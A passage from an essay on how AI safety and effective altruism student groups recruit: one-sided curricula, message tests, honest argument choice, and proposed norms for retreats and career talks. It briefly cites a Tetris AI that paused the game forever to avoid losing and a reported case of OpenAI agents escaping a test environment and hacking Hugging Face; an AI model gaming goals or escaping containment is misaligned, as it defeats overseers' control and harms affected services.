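Objections are much less visible. TAISI, a group in Toronto, ran an eight-week course in autumn 2025 that took students from an introduction to language models to technical governance. None of the eight weekly titles mentions objections, and the last week is about contributing to AI safety. The course is almost a copy of BlueDot Impact's alignment course. BlueDot recommends that beginners start with another course, the 25-hour *AGI Strategy*. One of its longest lessons, at 80 minutes, is about whether AI progress will get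 even faster. In the unit on harm, students rank the threats and then study one of four, such as catastrophic pandemics or a concentration of power. They can decide that one threat is less pressing than another, but no lesson title in that unit mentions that all four might be exaggerated.

| Course | Headings examined | Headings about objections to the case for AI risk | Nearest thing to criticism |
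|---|---|---|---|
| TAISI, autumn 2025 | 8 weekly titles | 0 | None in the titles |
| BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* | Titles of units 1 to 4 | 0 | Lesson on whether progress will speed up, in unit 2 |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | 5 subjects in the course summary | 0 | "Evidence for misalignment", second of the five |
| Harvard's AISST | 5 sample topics | 0 | How well current safety plans work, last of the five |

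The Harvard topics come from AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. None of the 22 headings mentions arguments against the importance of AI safety work. Counting headings undercounts critical readings, because a week on timelines may well include a sceptic's forecast, and AISST gives only a sample of its topics. A proper count would go reading by reading and include only texts by people who reject the case for AI safety work, since a believer's summary of their views may be a token version. Still, a student comparing the four descriptions would find no promise of hearing the other side. At least one student discussion group, by contrast, has opened with arguments for and against the importance of AI safety work.

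Groups also borrow from each other. Toronto's course is nearly a copy of BlueDot's, and BASIS, a group at Berkeley, adapted its policy course from Harvard's. Copying saves volunteers a lot of work and spreads good readings, but it also spreads omissions. A good session on objections at BlueDot or Harvard would probably spread to many campuses in the same way.

Recruits can find critical reading more easily at later stages. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, wants its fellows to find the blind spots in their own research strategy, but the *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* is meant for people who have already finished an introductory course. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, also for fellows, includes an article accusing Anthropic of backing away from its safety commitments. The compiler warns readers that the list reflects his own opinions and asks them to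 test its claims, which is a good way to disclose that the list is selective. By this stage, though, most people who doubt the danger have left, and those who remain mainly argue about which plan would work.

Irvine's organisers describe their course as a first step towards a career in technical AI safety research. That is frank, and students who sign up can't complain that the organisers hid their purpose. But it also puts the career before the question of whether it is needed.

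### Reasons to leave objections out

The simplest defence of the current courses is that they are short. Irvine's eight sessions take 12 to 16 hours, including the reading, so a session on objections would replace an eighth of the course. Toronto spends one week on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them) and another on the inner workings of neural networks. A student who has already decided to do this research needs both, but someone still deciding whether the danger is real has more need of the best argument that it isn't. Lack of time is therefore a better excuse for a technical course than for one that leads straight to a talk about Ruth's career.

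A second worry is false balance, the error of giving a fringe view equal time. A climate course that gave half its sessions to deniers would make this error, but AI risk, unlike climate science, divides informed people. Organisers still have to decide how much time each side deserves, and they are not neutral. They could let critics make part of this decision by asking a sceptical lecturer which objection she considers strongest and assigning that one. If they have a good reply, they can assign it too, and then ask the lecturer what she thinks of it.

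Beginners may also come away confused. O'Keefe found a small loss in persuasiveness when objections go unanswered, which suggests that some students will drift off. The organiser can help by giving her own answer and saying which side she finds more convincing, and O'Keefe's results suggest that an explicit conclusion will, if anything, help her case. Some objections have no good answer yet, and a student who learns this may be less sure in week eight than in week four. That confusion reflects the difficulty of the subject, and it is better than what the 2023 post describes, in which students are confused and believe the conclusion anyway.

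Outreach groups could test how objections affect their own students. Half the discussion groups would spend a session on a sceptic's strongest essay, and the other half would do the usual reading. A month later, an outsider would ask all the students to make the best case against their own view, and would show them a strong objection new to both halves. If the sceptic's session had only inoculated students against objections, they would dismiss the new one faster than the others did. If it had taught them to weigh arguments, they would describe the objection more accurately than the others, whatever they concluded.

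No club could learn this alone, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one O'Keefe found would require about 610 students in each condition, and more to allow for the influence that members of a discussion group have on one another. With twelve students in each course, that is at least a hundred clubs. Kairos, which supports more than a hundred student organisers a semester, is one of the few organisations that could arrange it.

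## Choosing AI risk arguments for effect: message tests and honesty

Finding out how objections affect students would take a hundred clubs, but finding out which arguments for AI risk people like is much easier, and researchers and campaigners have tested quite a few. The argument that works best on Ruth may not be the one that convinced her organiser, who then has to decide what to say. The organiser might:

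- simplify her own reason, leaving out steps that Ruth doesn't need yet;
- lead with a reason that she believes but that isn't why she does the work;
- use an argument she thinks is flawed, because it gets results.

Using a flawed argument on purpose is dishonest even if the conclusion is true. Simplifying is usually fine, since nobody can explain everything at a stall. People disagree most about whether organisers may lead with a reason that isn't their own, which message tests encourage them to do.

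### A pitch without longtermism

*Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (Nanda, 2022) proposed that groups stop opening with longtermism and other moral philosophy. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, thought it could be enough to argue either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime or that biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He called these claims "really weird" and thought newcomers were right to doubt them. He therefore wanted pitches to focus on them, because each additional claim could lose more people.

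This simplified Nanda's real reason. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, counting future people), and he didn't really identify as a longtermist. The 1% in his pitch also understated his view, since he put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20%.

An organiser who works on AI for the sake of future generations could give the same pitch word for word, but she would be leading with a reason that isn't hers. She can still do so honestly if she thinks that reason is enough by itself. Nanda's commenters disagreed about whether it is. One supposed that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would cost $100 billion. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, that saves 8 million lives on average, at $12,500 each. The commenter put the cost of saving a life with malaria medicine at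 about $4,500, which would make it the better use of money. Another thought the same reduction in risk would cost less than $10 billion, or under $1,250 a life, which would make AI work the better use. The two would be equally cost-effective if the reduction cost $36 billion.

An organiser who thinks the true price is near $100 billion can tell Ruth that the danger matters to people alive now. But she can't honestly say that, counting only those people, it is a better cause than malaria, because the organiser doesn't believe that.

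Another commenter complained that the pitch treated EA as if it meant AI and biology and relegated everyone else to a footnote. Nanda called this fair, and said he was happy to aim his outreach at getting more people into those two fields. He and a third commenter had conflicting impressions of students on introductory courses, though neither had counted how many reacted each way. Nanda thought many students found longtermism strange, while the commenter thought they accepted it easily but doubted the claims about risk. Nanda ended up content to keep some longtermism in the courses, as long as it came after the risks and students heard that they could work on the risks without accepting it.

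### Prizes for one-liners

In 2022 *$20K in Prizes: AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered to split $20,000 among roughly 20 to 40 short entries arguing that AI risk is real and important. It called for sound arguments, from single lines to paragraphs, aimed at policymakers, technology executives or machine learning researchers. The organisers planned to test the entries on each audience afterwards.

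A commenter complained that the prizes rewarded arguments "explicitly optimized to be convincing (rather than true)", and only arguments for one side. Moderators then moved the announcement off the site's front page, which they reserve for posts that try to explain rather than persuade. The commenter hadn't wanted to stop the contest, but thought mild disapproval would keep people from doing this sort of thing lightly. They also thought the organisers could have asked for quick, memorable explanations instead.

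Defenders replied that every movement pays people to write slogans once it has decided what it believes, and that the aim was to spread a conclusion, not debate it. Someone answered that the same defence could be used to excuse expelling dissidents, since movements do that too. Another commenter suggested also paying for the best arguments against AI risk, which might impress sceptics more. Another person replied that this would be a waste because the two sets of slogans might cancel out.

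The entries varied widely in honesty. One described an AI system that learned to play Tetris and paused the game forever when it was about to lose. This fairly simplifies a real worry, that a system may meet its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. Another quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke's joke that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and recommended listening to the computer scientist Stuart Russell on those grounds. That argument applies equally to many other elderly scientists, and Russell has much better arguments of his own.

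In August 2022, the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials* offered the same sum as an earlier call for shorter work, this time for longer pieces such as articles, videos and podcasts.

### Which experts, and which average

One entry for policymakers began "On average, experts estimate a 10-20% (?) probability of human extinction" (the question mark is in the original). Organisers often quote figures like this, and the problem is usually the word "average".

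The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the results for a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Half of the researchers therefore said 5% or less, and the other half must have averaged at least 27%. An organiser who says "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" is quoting a real result, but listeners may think that most researchers gave answers near 16%, when few may have.

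Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with expertise in AI and got results that either side could quote:

- 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
- 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

Some people must have agreed with both, which is reasonable because a risk can be worth attention and still be exaggerated. The sample is small and only about 10% of those invited replied, so neither figure is strong evidence about AI researchers in general.

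If an organiser knows how widely the answers differ and leaves this out to make the number more persuasive, she is using an argument she knows is flawed, even though every word is true. If she has seen only the headline, she has made an ordinary mistake. She could avoid both by adding a sentence such as "half of them said 5% or less".

### What the tests found

Machine learning researchers and EA members seem to like different arguments. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave about 28 researchers eight short introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, and rated Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* highest. They rated an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith,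 both popular in EA, lowest.

Gates and Burns called their study a pilot. The researchers who rated the pieces saw the authors' names and followed a set order, and Gates had made the talk that came second. The bigger problem is that the ratings did not measure how far each piece changed the reader's mind, which several people in the LessWrong discussion of the study wished Gates and Burns had asked. One commenter noted that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could enjoy them and carry on as before.

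Field did measure changes of opinion. He randomly assigned each expert one of four texts: Russell's explanation of the danger, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers rated Russell's text most favourably, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the four. Only 87 experts reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could have detected only a large difference.

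The general public seems easier to persuade. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans online, asked for their views on AI, gave them a packet of articles and asked again. They kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Four of the packets were neutral explanations, two of which described AI in human terms, for example as something that thinks and makes decisions. This wording made no substantial difference. A fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", collected published warnings of catastrophe. One passage compared AI with nuclear weapons and used the same image of a ticking clock as this summer's call for campus organisers. The 97 people who read this packet changed their views substantially in a single sitting, though the researchers did not check whether the change lasted.

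Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, challenged him with questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control if companies carry on unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The largest shifts were among people who knew the least.

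| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The survey had no comparison group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and only four of the 89 respondents were undergraduates. The "experts" who lowered their estimates were two people. Kestin and Soares point out that people who had just heard the case may have felt some pressure to give a higher estimate, even anonymously.

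Campaigners have also tested messages, and they favour those about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no link to their own lives. In their tests on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children did better.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports on focus groups held this July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. The firm recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing how OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and only then raising catastrophe. An organiser who worries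 mainly about extinction but opens with data centres is leading with a reason that isn't her own.

### Why a winning argument can be wrong

An argument can do well in all of these tests and still be unsound, because the people judging it mostly don't know whether it is true. For example, a contributor to the 2022 competition praised a line from a documentary that Christian activists made during the "satanic panic", when many Americans wrongly came to believe that secret devil-worshippers were abusing children. An expert in the film told viewers that they needn't believe in the occult themselves, since other people did and would do bad things because of it. The contributor found the documentary very funny but thought this line was simple and effective.

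Choosing arguments by effect can also make a collection of them worse. Suppose a group writes ten sound arguments and ten flawed ones, and keeps those that persuade more than half of a test audience. The flawed ones may pass more often, because it is easier to write a striking argument when you ignore awkward facts. If two sound arguments and four flawed ones pass, the flawed share rises from half to two-thirds without anyone intending it.

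Tests on people who can spot a flaw are better evidence, since O'Keefe found that strong arguments gain an advantage when people think harder. The Harvard results are awkward for Soares because the people who knew the subject best changed their views least. They may have already heard the arguments and made up their minds, or they may have seen what was wrong with them, and before-and-after surveys can't distinguish these explanations. Kestin and Soares take the audience's greater confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but an audience taken in by a bad argument would become more confident too.

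Researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot complained that some pieces were speculative, philosophical and lacking in empirical evidence. These may be objections to the argument, though a recruiter might treat them as complaints about style and look for a technical author. One commenter warned that the study seemed to assume that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work, and wanted to know why knowledgeable people disagreed.

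AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of the American public. The researchers had been writing up arguments for AI risk and wanted to know whether the ones they found least compelling would also fail with the public. They called the results "very confusing". The results would probably have been clearer if the public had reliably preferred the better arguments.

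### What happens when the reasons differ

Rohin Shah objected that flawed arguments lead people to useless solutions, and the same objection applies to true arguments that aren't the organiser's own. Shah was responding to a proposal that EA make AI risk seem less strange by discussing milder failures first. He said that people who worry about those failures will sensibly work on fixing them. They might design a switch that replaces a misbehaving recommendation system with a plain list of the newest posts, campaign against autonomous weapons, or build simpler systems that follow rules people can read. Shah thought most such work helps slightly but does little about the kind of AI that could cause extinction.

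This matters more for recruiting than for politics. A voter who supports safety testing because she fears for her job supports the same policy as one who fears extinction. But Ruth will spend years choosing between projects, and her reason for joining will guide her choices. If she joined because of data centres, she may do good work on data centres, but the organiser who wanted someone to study deceptive AI will have recruited the wrong person.

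Shah agreed that a milder argument might still lead people to the stronger one later. He also agreed that a skilled speaker can make the real argument sound less strange without changing it, and he tries to do so himself. But he guessed that only about 50 people in the world could do this well for AI risk, and lowered his guess to about 30 after asking some people to try. He worried that everyone else would end up making true but vague claims, such as "AI could be really dangerous", which might mean extinction or a chess-playing robot that breaks a child's finger.

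An organiser who hides her real reason also prevents Ruth from arguing against it. Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* makes a similar point about people who reject an idea for one reason but give another, so that answering the stated reason changes nothing. Ruth may spend an evening showing that AI won't take most jobs, and find the organiser untroubled and ready with a different argument. Ruth has learned nothing about whether the organiser's actual view is right, and the organiser has missed a chance to hear what a clever newcomer thinks of it.

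### In defence of choosing the argument

Speakers should adapt their arguments to their audience. A machine learning researcher who asks for experiments should get experiments, even from an organiser who first became worried by reading philosophy. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter recommended starting from ideas that already fit the listener's views and letting her work out where they lead. Another reader was alarmed and wanted arguments chosen because they are true, not because they are convincing. The commenter replied that nothing untrue should be said, and that people who think AI is safe would be welcome to use the same method. If both sides did so, the commenter expected the truer arguments to win. Being willing to let opponents use the same method is a good test of fairness, but it works only if the listener hears both sides, and a first-year student in an AI safety club usually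 hears one.

A person can also have several reasons for working on AI that would each be enough, such as helping people alive now, helping future generations, and finding the problem interesting. She misleads nobody by giving whichever reason the listener cares about, provided it really would be enough without the others. She should have checked this, with something like the $36 billion calculation for Nanda's pitch, rather than only noticed that the reason persuades people.

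The remaining defence, that all professionals choose the arguments most likely to work, holds better for policymakers than for students. Lawyers, charities and campaigners do this without being called liars, but a judge knows that a lawyer represents one side, and a policymaker knows the same of a lobbyist. The 2022 competition aimed at audiences like these, who can mostly allow for one-sided arguments. A student who comes for career advice expects guidance, and will take the argument she hears as the best reason the adviser knows.

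### Two questions about any argument

An organiser can check an argument by asking herself whether she would keep her view if the argument failed. If she would, she can then ask whether she would tell Ruth that her view doesn't depend on it.

Nanda's pitch does well because his conclusion depended on the argument he gave. He wrote that readers who reject his claims about risk should disagree with most of how EA spends its resources. A longtermist who uses his pitch would keep her view even if the argument failed, but she can make that clear by adding, "I think this is reason enough, though I mostly do it for future generations." The opening about data centres is harder to fix, because few campaigners would want to add that they would be just as worried if every data centre ran on solar power.

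Survey figures often fail the first question. If the next survey of AI researchers gave a median of 1%, most organisers would probably carry on, and might say that the researchers hadn't thought about it properly. Organisers who would do this are quoting the researchers for their authority while being ready to ignore them. They could honestly quote the figures as evidence that the worry isn't fringe, which is about all the survey shows.

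A poster has no room for answers to these questions, but an organiser can still ask herself whether she would stand by its line if a student questioned it. The Clarke joke would fail that test. Some people also don't know why they believe what they do. Nanda was unusually frank that spending time with EAs made AI safety work feel exciting and high-status to him, and that much of his motivation came from this. He could still say which claims would have to be false for the work to be pointless, and Ruth needs to know that. If the organiser doesn't volunteer it over coffee, Ruth can ask her which argument convinced her and what she would do if it turned out to be wrong.

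## Proposed norms for honest recruiting

Ruth can protect herself by asking good questions, but a first-year student shouldn't have to know which ones to ask. Organisers and their critics have proposed rules that would give recruiters more of that responsibility. Most of the rules began in forum posts and comments, and CEA has written others into its guidance.

### Methods that students would dislike if they knew

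In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking proposes the broadest rule, that a group shouldn't do something if many people "would find it creepy" to know about it. This is close to the openness test for manipulation. Hawking's main examples are reading out a persuasive script and logging a private conversation in a contact database without asking. One of Hawking's friends said he would "run far" from almost any group whose recruiter recited someone else's speech, even if its beliefs seemed harmless.

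Many organisers no longer find these methods strange, so they are poor judges of what outsiders would find creepy. Hawking therefore advises them to ask a handful of friends outside EA before starting anything new. If 30% of students would dislike a practice, the chance that at least one of five friends dislikes it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If only 10% would, the chance falls to 41%. Friends are more forgiving than strangers, so the real chances are probably lower.

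The rule doesn't catch some bad practices. Few students would call a one-sided reading list creepy, because teachers choose the readings in most courses. An organiser could also misuse the rule to hide what the group believes, since many people find talk of human extinction much creepier than a database. One commenter on Hawking's post, who wanted groups to seem less like cults, suggested steering beginners away from subjects such as cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), which would make a group look less odd but no more honest. The rule works better if organisers apply it only to their methods and are frank about their beliefs.

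Free books raise a similar problem. Another commenter proposed lending books, partly to avoid the comparison with free Bibles, and someone replied that meetups in Boston already did this. A third person remembered finishing a borrowed book within a couple of weeks so as not to keep the organiser waiting. Lending costs less than giving and looks better, but it puts slightly more pressure on the reader.

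### Respect, criticism and outside scrutiny

Hawking has no problem with free pizza at discussions, but objects to groups where people feel they must say AI safety matters to get respect and friends, because some will then say it for that reason. Organisers can't make respect and friendship fully independent of agreement, since nobody can decide to like everyone equally. But they control introductions, conference places and references, and can offer these to everyone who finishes the course, whatever their views.

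Hawking also tells organisers to assume that they are harder for newcomers to criticise than they realise, and to reward criticism in front of other people who might offer some. In CEA's advice to new groups, McCurdy encourages organisers to admit when they don't know an answer: "You are not a teacher. You are a fellow explorer." A commenter on Hawking's post suggested that a discussion leader who is stuck should name someone who can answer, or arrange to return to the question after the session. This would have helped Hawking's friend, whose organisers thanked him for his criticism but never returned to it.

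Besides asking for feedback from people who left, Hawking proposed a red team, an organisation to look for faults in CEA's and funders' strategies and in individual student groups' work. A commenter asked CEA to release the training materials from its starter programme for new groups so that outsiders could criticise them. A CEA staff member replied that the team hoped to share the next round's materials and would welcome criticism. McCurdy published the main points of the programme's opening session the same year. Outsiders can therefore criticise some of the advice, but a red team would also need to attend dinners and talk to people who had left.

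### Notes and career talks

The most practical proposal about notes on members came from a commenter who thought contact databases were useful if groups were open about them. An organiser would ask members which causes and opportunities interest them, and explain that the group will keep the answers to send them suitable jobs and events. The group would delete the answers on request. Members would know what the record says because they supplied it.

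This doesn't cover an organiser's own impressions, such as "very promising" or "still has doubts about AI". Ruth can't give meaningful consent to a note if she doesn't know what is in it. The simplest remedy is for organisers to write only what they would be willing to show her.

Career advisers could also state their aims at the start of a conversation. CEA's *One on ones* advises explaining that these meetings are a regular activity of the group, but that doesn't tell a student what the adviser hopes she will do. ElliotTep's rules for fundraisers would require the adviser to tell her. An adviser could tell Ruth that he thinks AI safety is the most important work she could do, that his group's grant report counts people who go into it, and that he will still try to help with whatever she wants.

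This takes about fifteen seconds and gives Ruth a reason to get a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain. It doesn't remove his bias, and she may even trust him more because he was frank.

### Time to read and freedom to leave

Banerjee's complaint about his retreat suggests another rule, that events should include time to read and check claims. A retreat from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon has about 27 waking hours, and two free hours each afternoon would take up 15% of them. Organisers can spare that, but they would have to tell guests that reading alone is a normal way to spend the time, or the sociable ones will fill it with more conversations.

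People also need to be able to drift away. If someone stops coming and the group has reached out a few times, McCurdy thinks it may be best to let them go. She warns that "sales funnel" tactics at this point come across as pushy.

An invented example shows why the first message is easier to defend than the third. Suppose 100 students have stopped coming. Of these, 20 were only busy and would be glad to return, while the other 80 would prefer not to hear from the group. Each message brings back half of the busy students who are still away.

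| Message | Students who return | Unwanted messages | Unwanted messages per returning student |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Second | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| Third | 2.5 | 80 | 32 |

Where to stop depends on how much an unwanted email annoys people, but each message is a worse bargain than the one before.

McCurdy also asks organisers to watch whether women, ethnic minorities or poorer students leave more often than others, since that may mean the group is unwelcoming. She doesn't ask them to check whether critics leave more often, and treats disagreement with EA's core ideas as a good reason to leave. Groups could follow both her advice and Hawking's by finding out whether critics who left ever got a proper reply.

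### CEA's official texts

CEA's guidance for student groups is gentler than its critics might expect. McCurdy calls EA "an opportunity, not a recruitment drive" and tells organisers not to present it as a guilt trip. *Guide to talking about effective altruism* warns against making EA sound like an exclusive in-group or implying there is only one right way to practise it.

One reason the guide gives is that rigidity might put people off and slow the movement's growth. This is a weak basis for a rule about honesty, because an organiser who found that overconfidence recruited more people would have no reason to follow it. McCurdy also argues that honesty attracts better people, but she mentions virtue as a separate reason to be honest.

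CEA's growth principles mostly protect the quality of its programmes. Li and colleagues promise that CEA will not lower important standards to meet its targets, overstretch mentors or dilute EA's ideas to raise participation. These commitments are useful, but an organiser could keep them all and still press a student too hard. The third principle also conflicts with Hawking's advice to consult outsiders first. Under that principle, having "never done this before" is a reason for CEA to try something, though staff should remain principled and responsible. CEA has also asked student organisers not to change their strategy much in response to its focus on growth.

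An older CEA policy concerns accuracy. CEA uses "fidelity" to mean how much of an idea's detail survives when people pass it on. Its model compares ways of spreading EA by four things:

- breadth, or how many ideas the speaker can cover;
- depth, or how much nuance she can add;
- environment, or whether the listener is in a setting where people readily change their minds;
- feedback, or whether the speaker can correct the message over time.

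A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, and a long private conversation does well. CEA's main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. A 15-page philosophy paper could explain when this makes sense, but newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." CEA therefore moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. It has since loosened this policy a little. Li and colleagues report that CEA greatly increased spending on marketing and communications in 2025, though only to 4% of its total spending.

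Organisers who follow the fidelity model are less likely to mislead people by oversimplifying. But the model favours multi-day events and long private talks, the settings that worry critics of recruiting most. The problem is its third criterion, which calls for a setting where people readily change their minds. Such a setting can help them accept a mistake as easily as a truth. The model also assumes that many people would like EA's ideas if they understood them, so an organiser who relies on it too heavily may take every refusal for a misunderstanding.

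### Recruiting openly for AI safety

Groups now largely follow hbesceli's rule about recruiting openly for AI safety, since AI safety has its own student clubs. A Cambridge organiser who had worked in community building since 2015 came to prefer groups built around a single cause or project because they require a more manageable commitment and members needn't make EA part of their identity.

hbesceli's wider rule, that EA should inform people and not persuade them, remains contested. CEA's strategy includes "honest and positive messaging", and he asks what CEA should do when something true and relevant isn't positive. He fears that a habit of telling positive stories will drive away the people who care most about the truth. He also dislikes such stories because he would rather decide for himself what to think of EA.

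A group could satisfy both him and Félix Dorn, who didn't want to open with EA's faults, by publishing its unflattering figures where curious people can find them. For example, a club that advertises its alumni's jobs could also state how many people dropped out of its course.

| Norm | Where it comes from | Harm it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid methods many people would find creepy, and ask outsiders first | Hawking | Hidden techniques | Proposed |
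| Don't trade respect or friendship for agreement | Hawking | Insincere belief | Proposed |
| Ask leavers for feedback and set up a red team | Hawking | Damage nobody sees | Proposed; CEA published part of its training advice |
| Keep notes openly and delete them on request | A commenter on Hawking's post | Secret records | Proposed |
| State aims and interests before giving career advice | The arguments of hbesceli and ElliotTep | Biased advice | CEA asks organisers to explain the topic, not their interests |
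| Give people time to read | Banerjee's complaint | Claims nobody can check | Some AI safety courses read during meetings |
| Invite people, and let them leave | McCurdy | Guilt and nagging | CEA guidance |
| Don't dilute ideas or lower standards to meet targets | Li and colleagues | Growth at the expense of quality | CEA policy |
| Prefer channels that preserve detail | CEA's fidelity model | Distorted ideas | Adopted, then loosened slightly |
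| Recruit for AI safety openly | hbesceli | Hidden aims | Largely adopted, through separate groups |
| Inform people and don't persuade them | hbesceli | A one-sided picture | Disputed |

### An invitation to a free retreat

Suppose that Ruth's AI safety club is planning a spring retreat, and her discussion leader writes to her:

> A few of us are going to a cabin by a lake for the weekend and I immediately thought of you! It's all free. There are only two places left, so can you tell me tonight?

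Every sentence may be true. To apply Hawking's rule, he has to imagine what she would dislike finding out later. She might learn that the weekend was meant to move people into AI safety careers, or that he thought of her because she had been easy to convince. A version that follows the norms would be longer:

> Our club is holding a retreat on 12–14 March, for up to 20 people, to help you decide whether to work on AI safety. We're sending this email to everyone who took the autumn course. Most of the organisers hope you will work on AI safety, but we'll be just as happy to help you decide against it. Kairos is paying for the house, food and travel. You'll have two free hours each afternoon, and the reading folder includes work by two critics. We won't keep notes on what you say. If you want to go home early, one of us will drive you. Please reply by 1 March so that we can book beds. If too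 many people want to come, we'll draw names, and we plan to run another retreat in the autumn.

By sending this email to everyone, he avoids choosing the students who already agree with him. Open invitations are also common practice. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) describes university retreats as events for 15 to 25 people, generally open to the whole group, though some groups select guests. Ruth's more sceptical friend from the course will get the same email, and they can discuss it before either replies.

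The promises are harder to keep than to write. Someone has to stay able to drive each night. The organisers must be content with a guest who decides against AI safety, and they shouldn't write "just as happy" if they wouldn't be. If Ruth declines, her discussion leader should treat her as he did before.

Even with the honest email, the club still has to decide how to run the weekend. The Centre for Effective Altruism distinguishes retreats with a single objective, such as helping recent graduates of the introductory course with their career plans, from unconferences, where guests suggest and lead the sessions. The club is planning the first kind but could include a few guest-led sessions. Ruth's friend could lead one on why he doubts the forecasts, so that guests hear the doubts from someone who holds them as well as reading critics in a folder.

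### Where the norms conflict

Some of the rules conflict. Students who ask a group to delete their contact details are probably among those whose criticism it most needs, but after deleting the details, the group can't write to ask for it. The group could put one optional question on the deletion form, but should delete the details whether or not the student answers.

McCurdy also advises organisers to spend time in proportion to impact, which means giving most of it to the most engaged members. Hawking wants feedback from everyone and visible attention for critics. An organiser with four spare hours a week can't do both fully. Reserving a fixed share, such as one hour in four, for people who are sceptical or have left would help, because otherwise the enthusiastic members will take all four.

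Rules against persuasion can also conflict with candour. A commenter on McCurdy's advice thought organisers were already too humble. The commenter argued that newcomers who ask about a cause usually want to know what EA concludes about it, that there is often a clear answer, and that a vague reply about EA respecting many values would be less helpful and less honest. Organisers can avoid this by giving their conclusion, how sure they are and the best reason to doubt it, which is still persuasion but lets Ruth argue with them.

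### Who would enforce them

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has little power over how student groups recruit. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, CEA's community health team can advise groups and keep people who have caused harm out of events such as EA Global. That penalty is for serious misconduct, and nobody would use it against a student who wrote a vague invitation. In CEA's *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture*, the team tells organisers "We aren't here to tell you what to do". People can contact the team anonymously. But if a complaint concerns a CEA employee, the team has to tell CEA's legal team and may pass the case to its personnel staff. Any employer might do the same, though the student's complaint then ends up with the organisation she is complaining about.

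British charity fundraisers face stricter rules. Their code of practice forbids undue pressure on donors, and the public can complain to a regulator that is separate from the charity. Student recruiting could use the same idea of undue pressure, but a similar complaints system would work badly. Fundraisers are often paid professionals, whereas student organisers are mostly volunteers who graduate within a few years, so many would have left before a regulator reached a decision.

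Funders could act faster. CEA once attached conditions to organisers' stipends, and Kairos or CEA could similarly fund a retreat only if its organisers agree to tell guests who is paying and why, ask before keeping notes, and arrange a way home for anyone who wants to leave. To check, a funder could phone three random guests from each of 100 groups every semester, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes a call.

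The weakness is that funders also want results. *Growing requires growth* describes McCurdy's job as Director of Community Growth at CEA, which McCurdy has since given up. CEA advertised for a successor to oversee its groups, courses, online work and conferences. Whoever holds that job would judge complaints about recruiting while being responsible for the number of recruits. Someone outside the growth team should judge the complaints instead.

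### The danger of too much caution

Several people think critics underestimate the downsides of caution. One commenter on Hawking's post imagined organisers working so hard to avoid looking like a cult that they put off talented people. People replying to hbesceli made the familiar arguments that missing out on growth does harm and that time may be short.

These are good arguments against rules that stop organisers approaching people, but much weaker ones against rules about what to tell them. Suppose 18 of 30 students would accept the first invitation to the lake and 14 would accept the second, honest one. Of the four who stay away, perhaps three would have felt misled on arrival and one would have loved it. The club would then lose one happy guest by sending the honest email, whereas a rule against inviting first-year students at all would lose it every guest who would have been glad to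 come.

The one lost guest still matters, and the organiser will probably never learn who she was. The mention of careers might have put her off, or the offer of a lift home, which could make the weekend sound more ominous than it is. The club could soften the wording and test it on a few friends, as Hawking suggests. It could also invite her again in the autumn.
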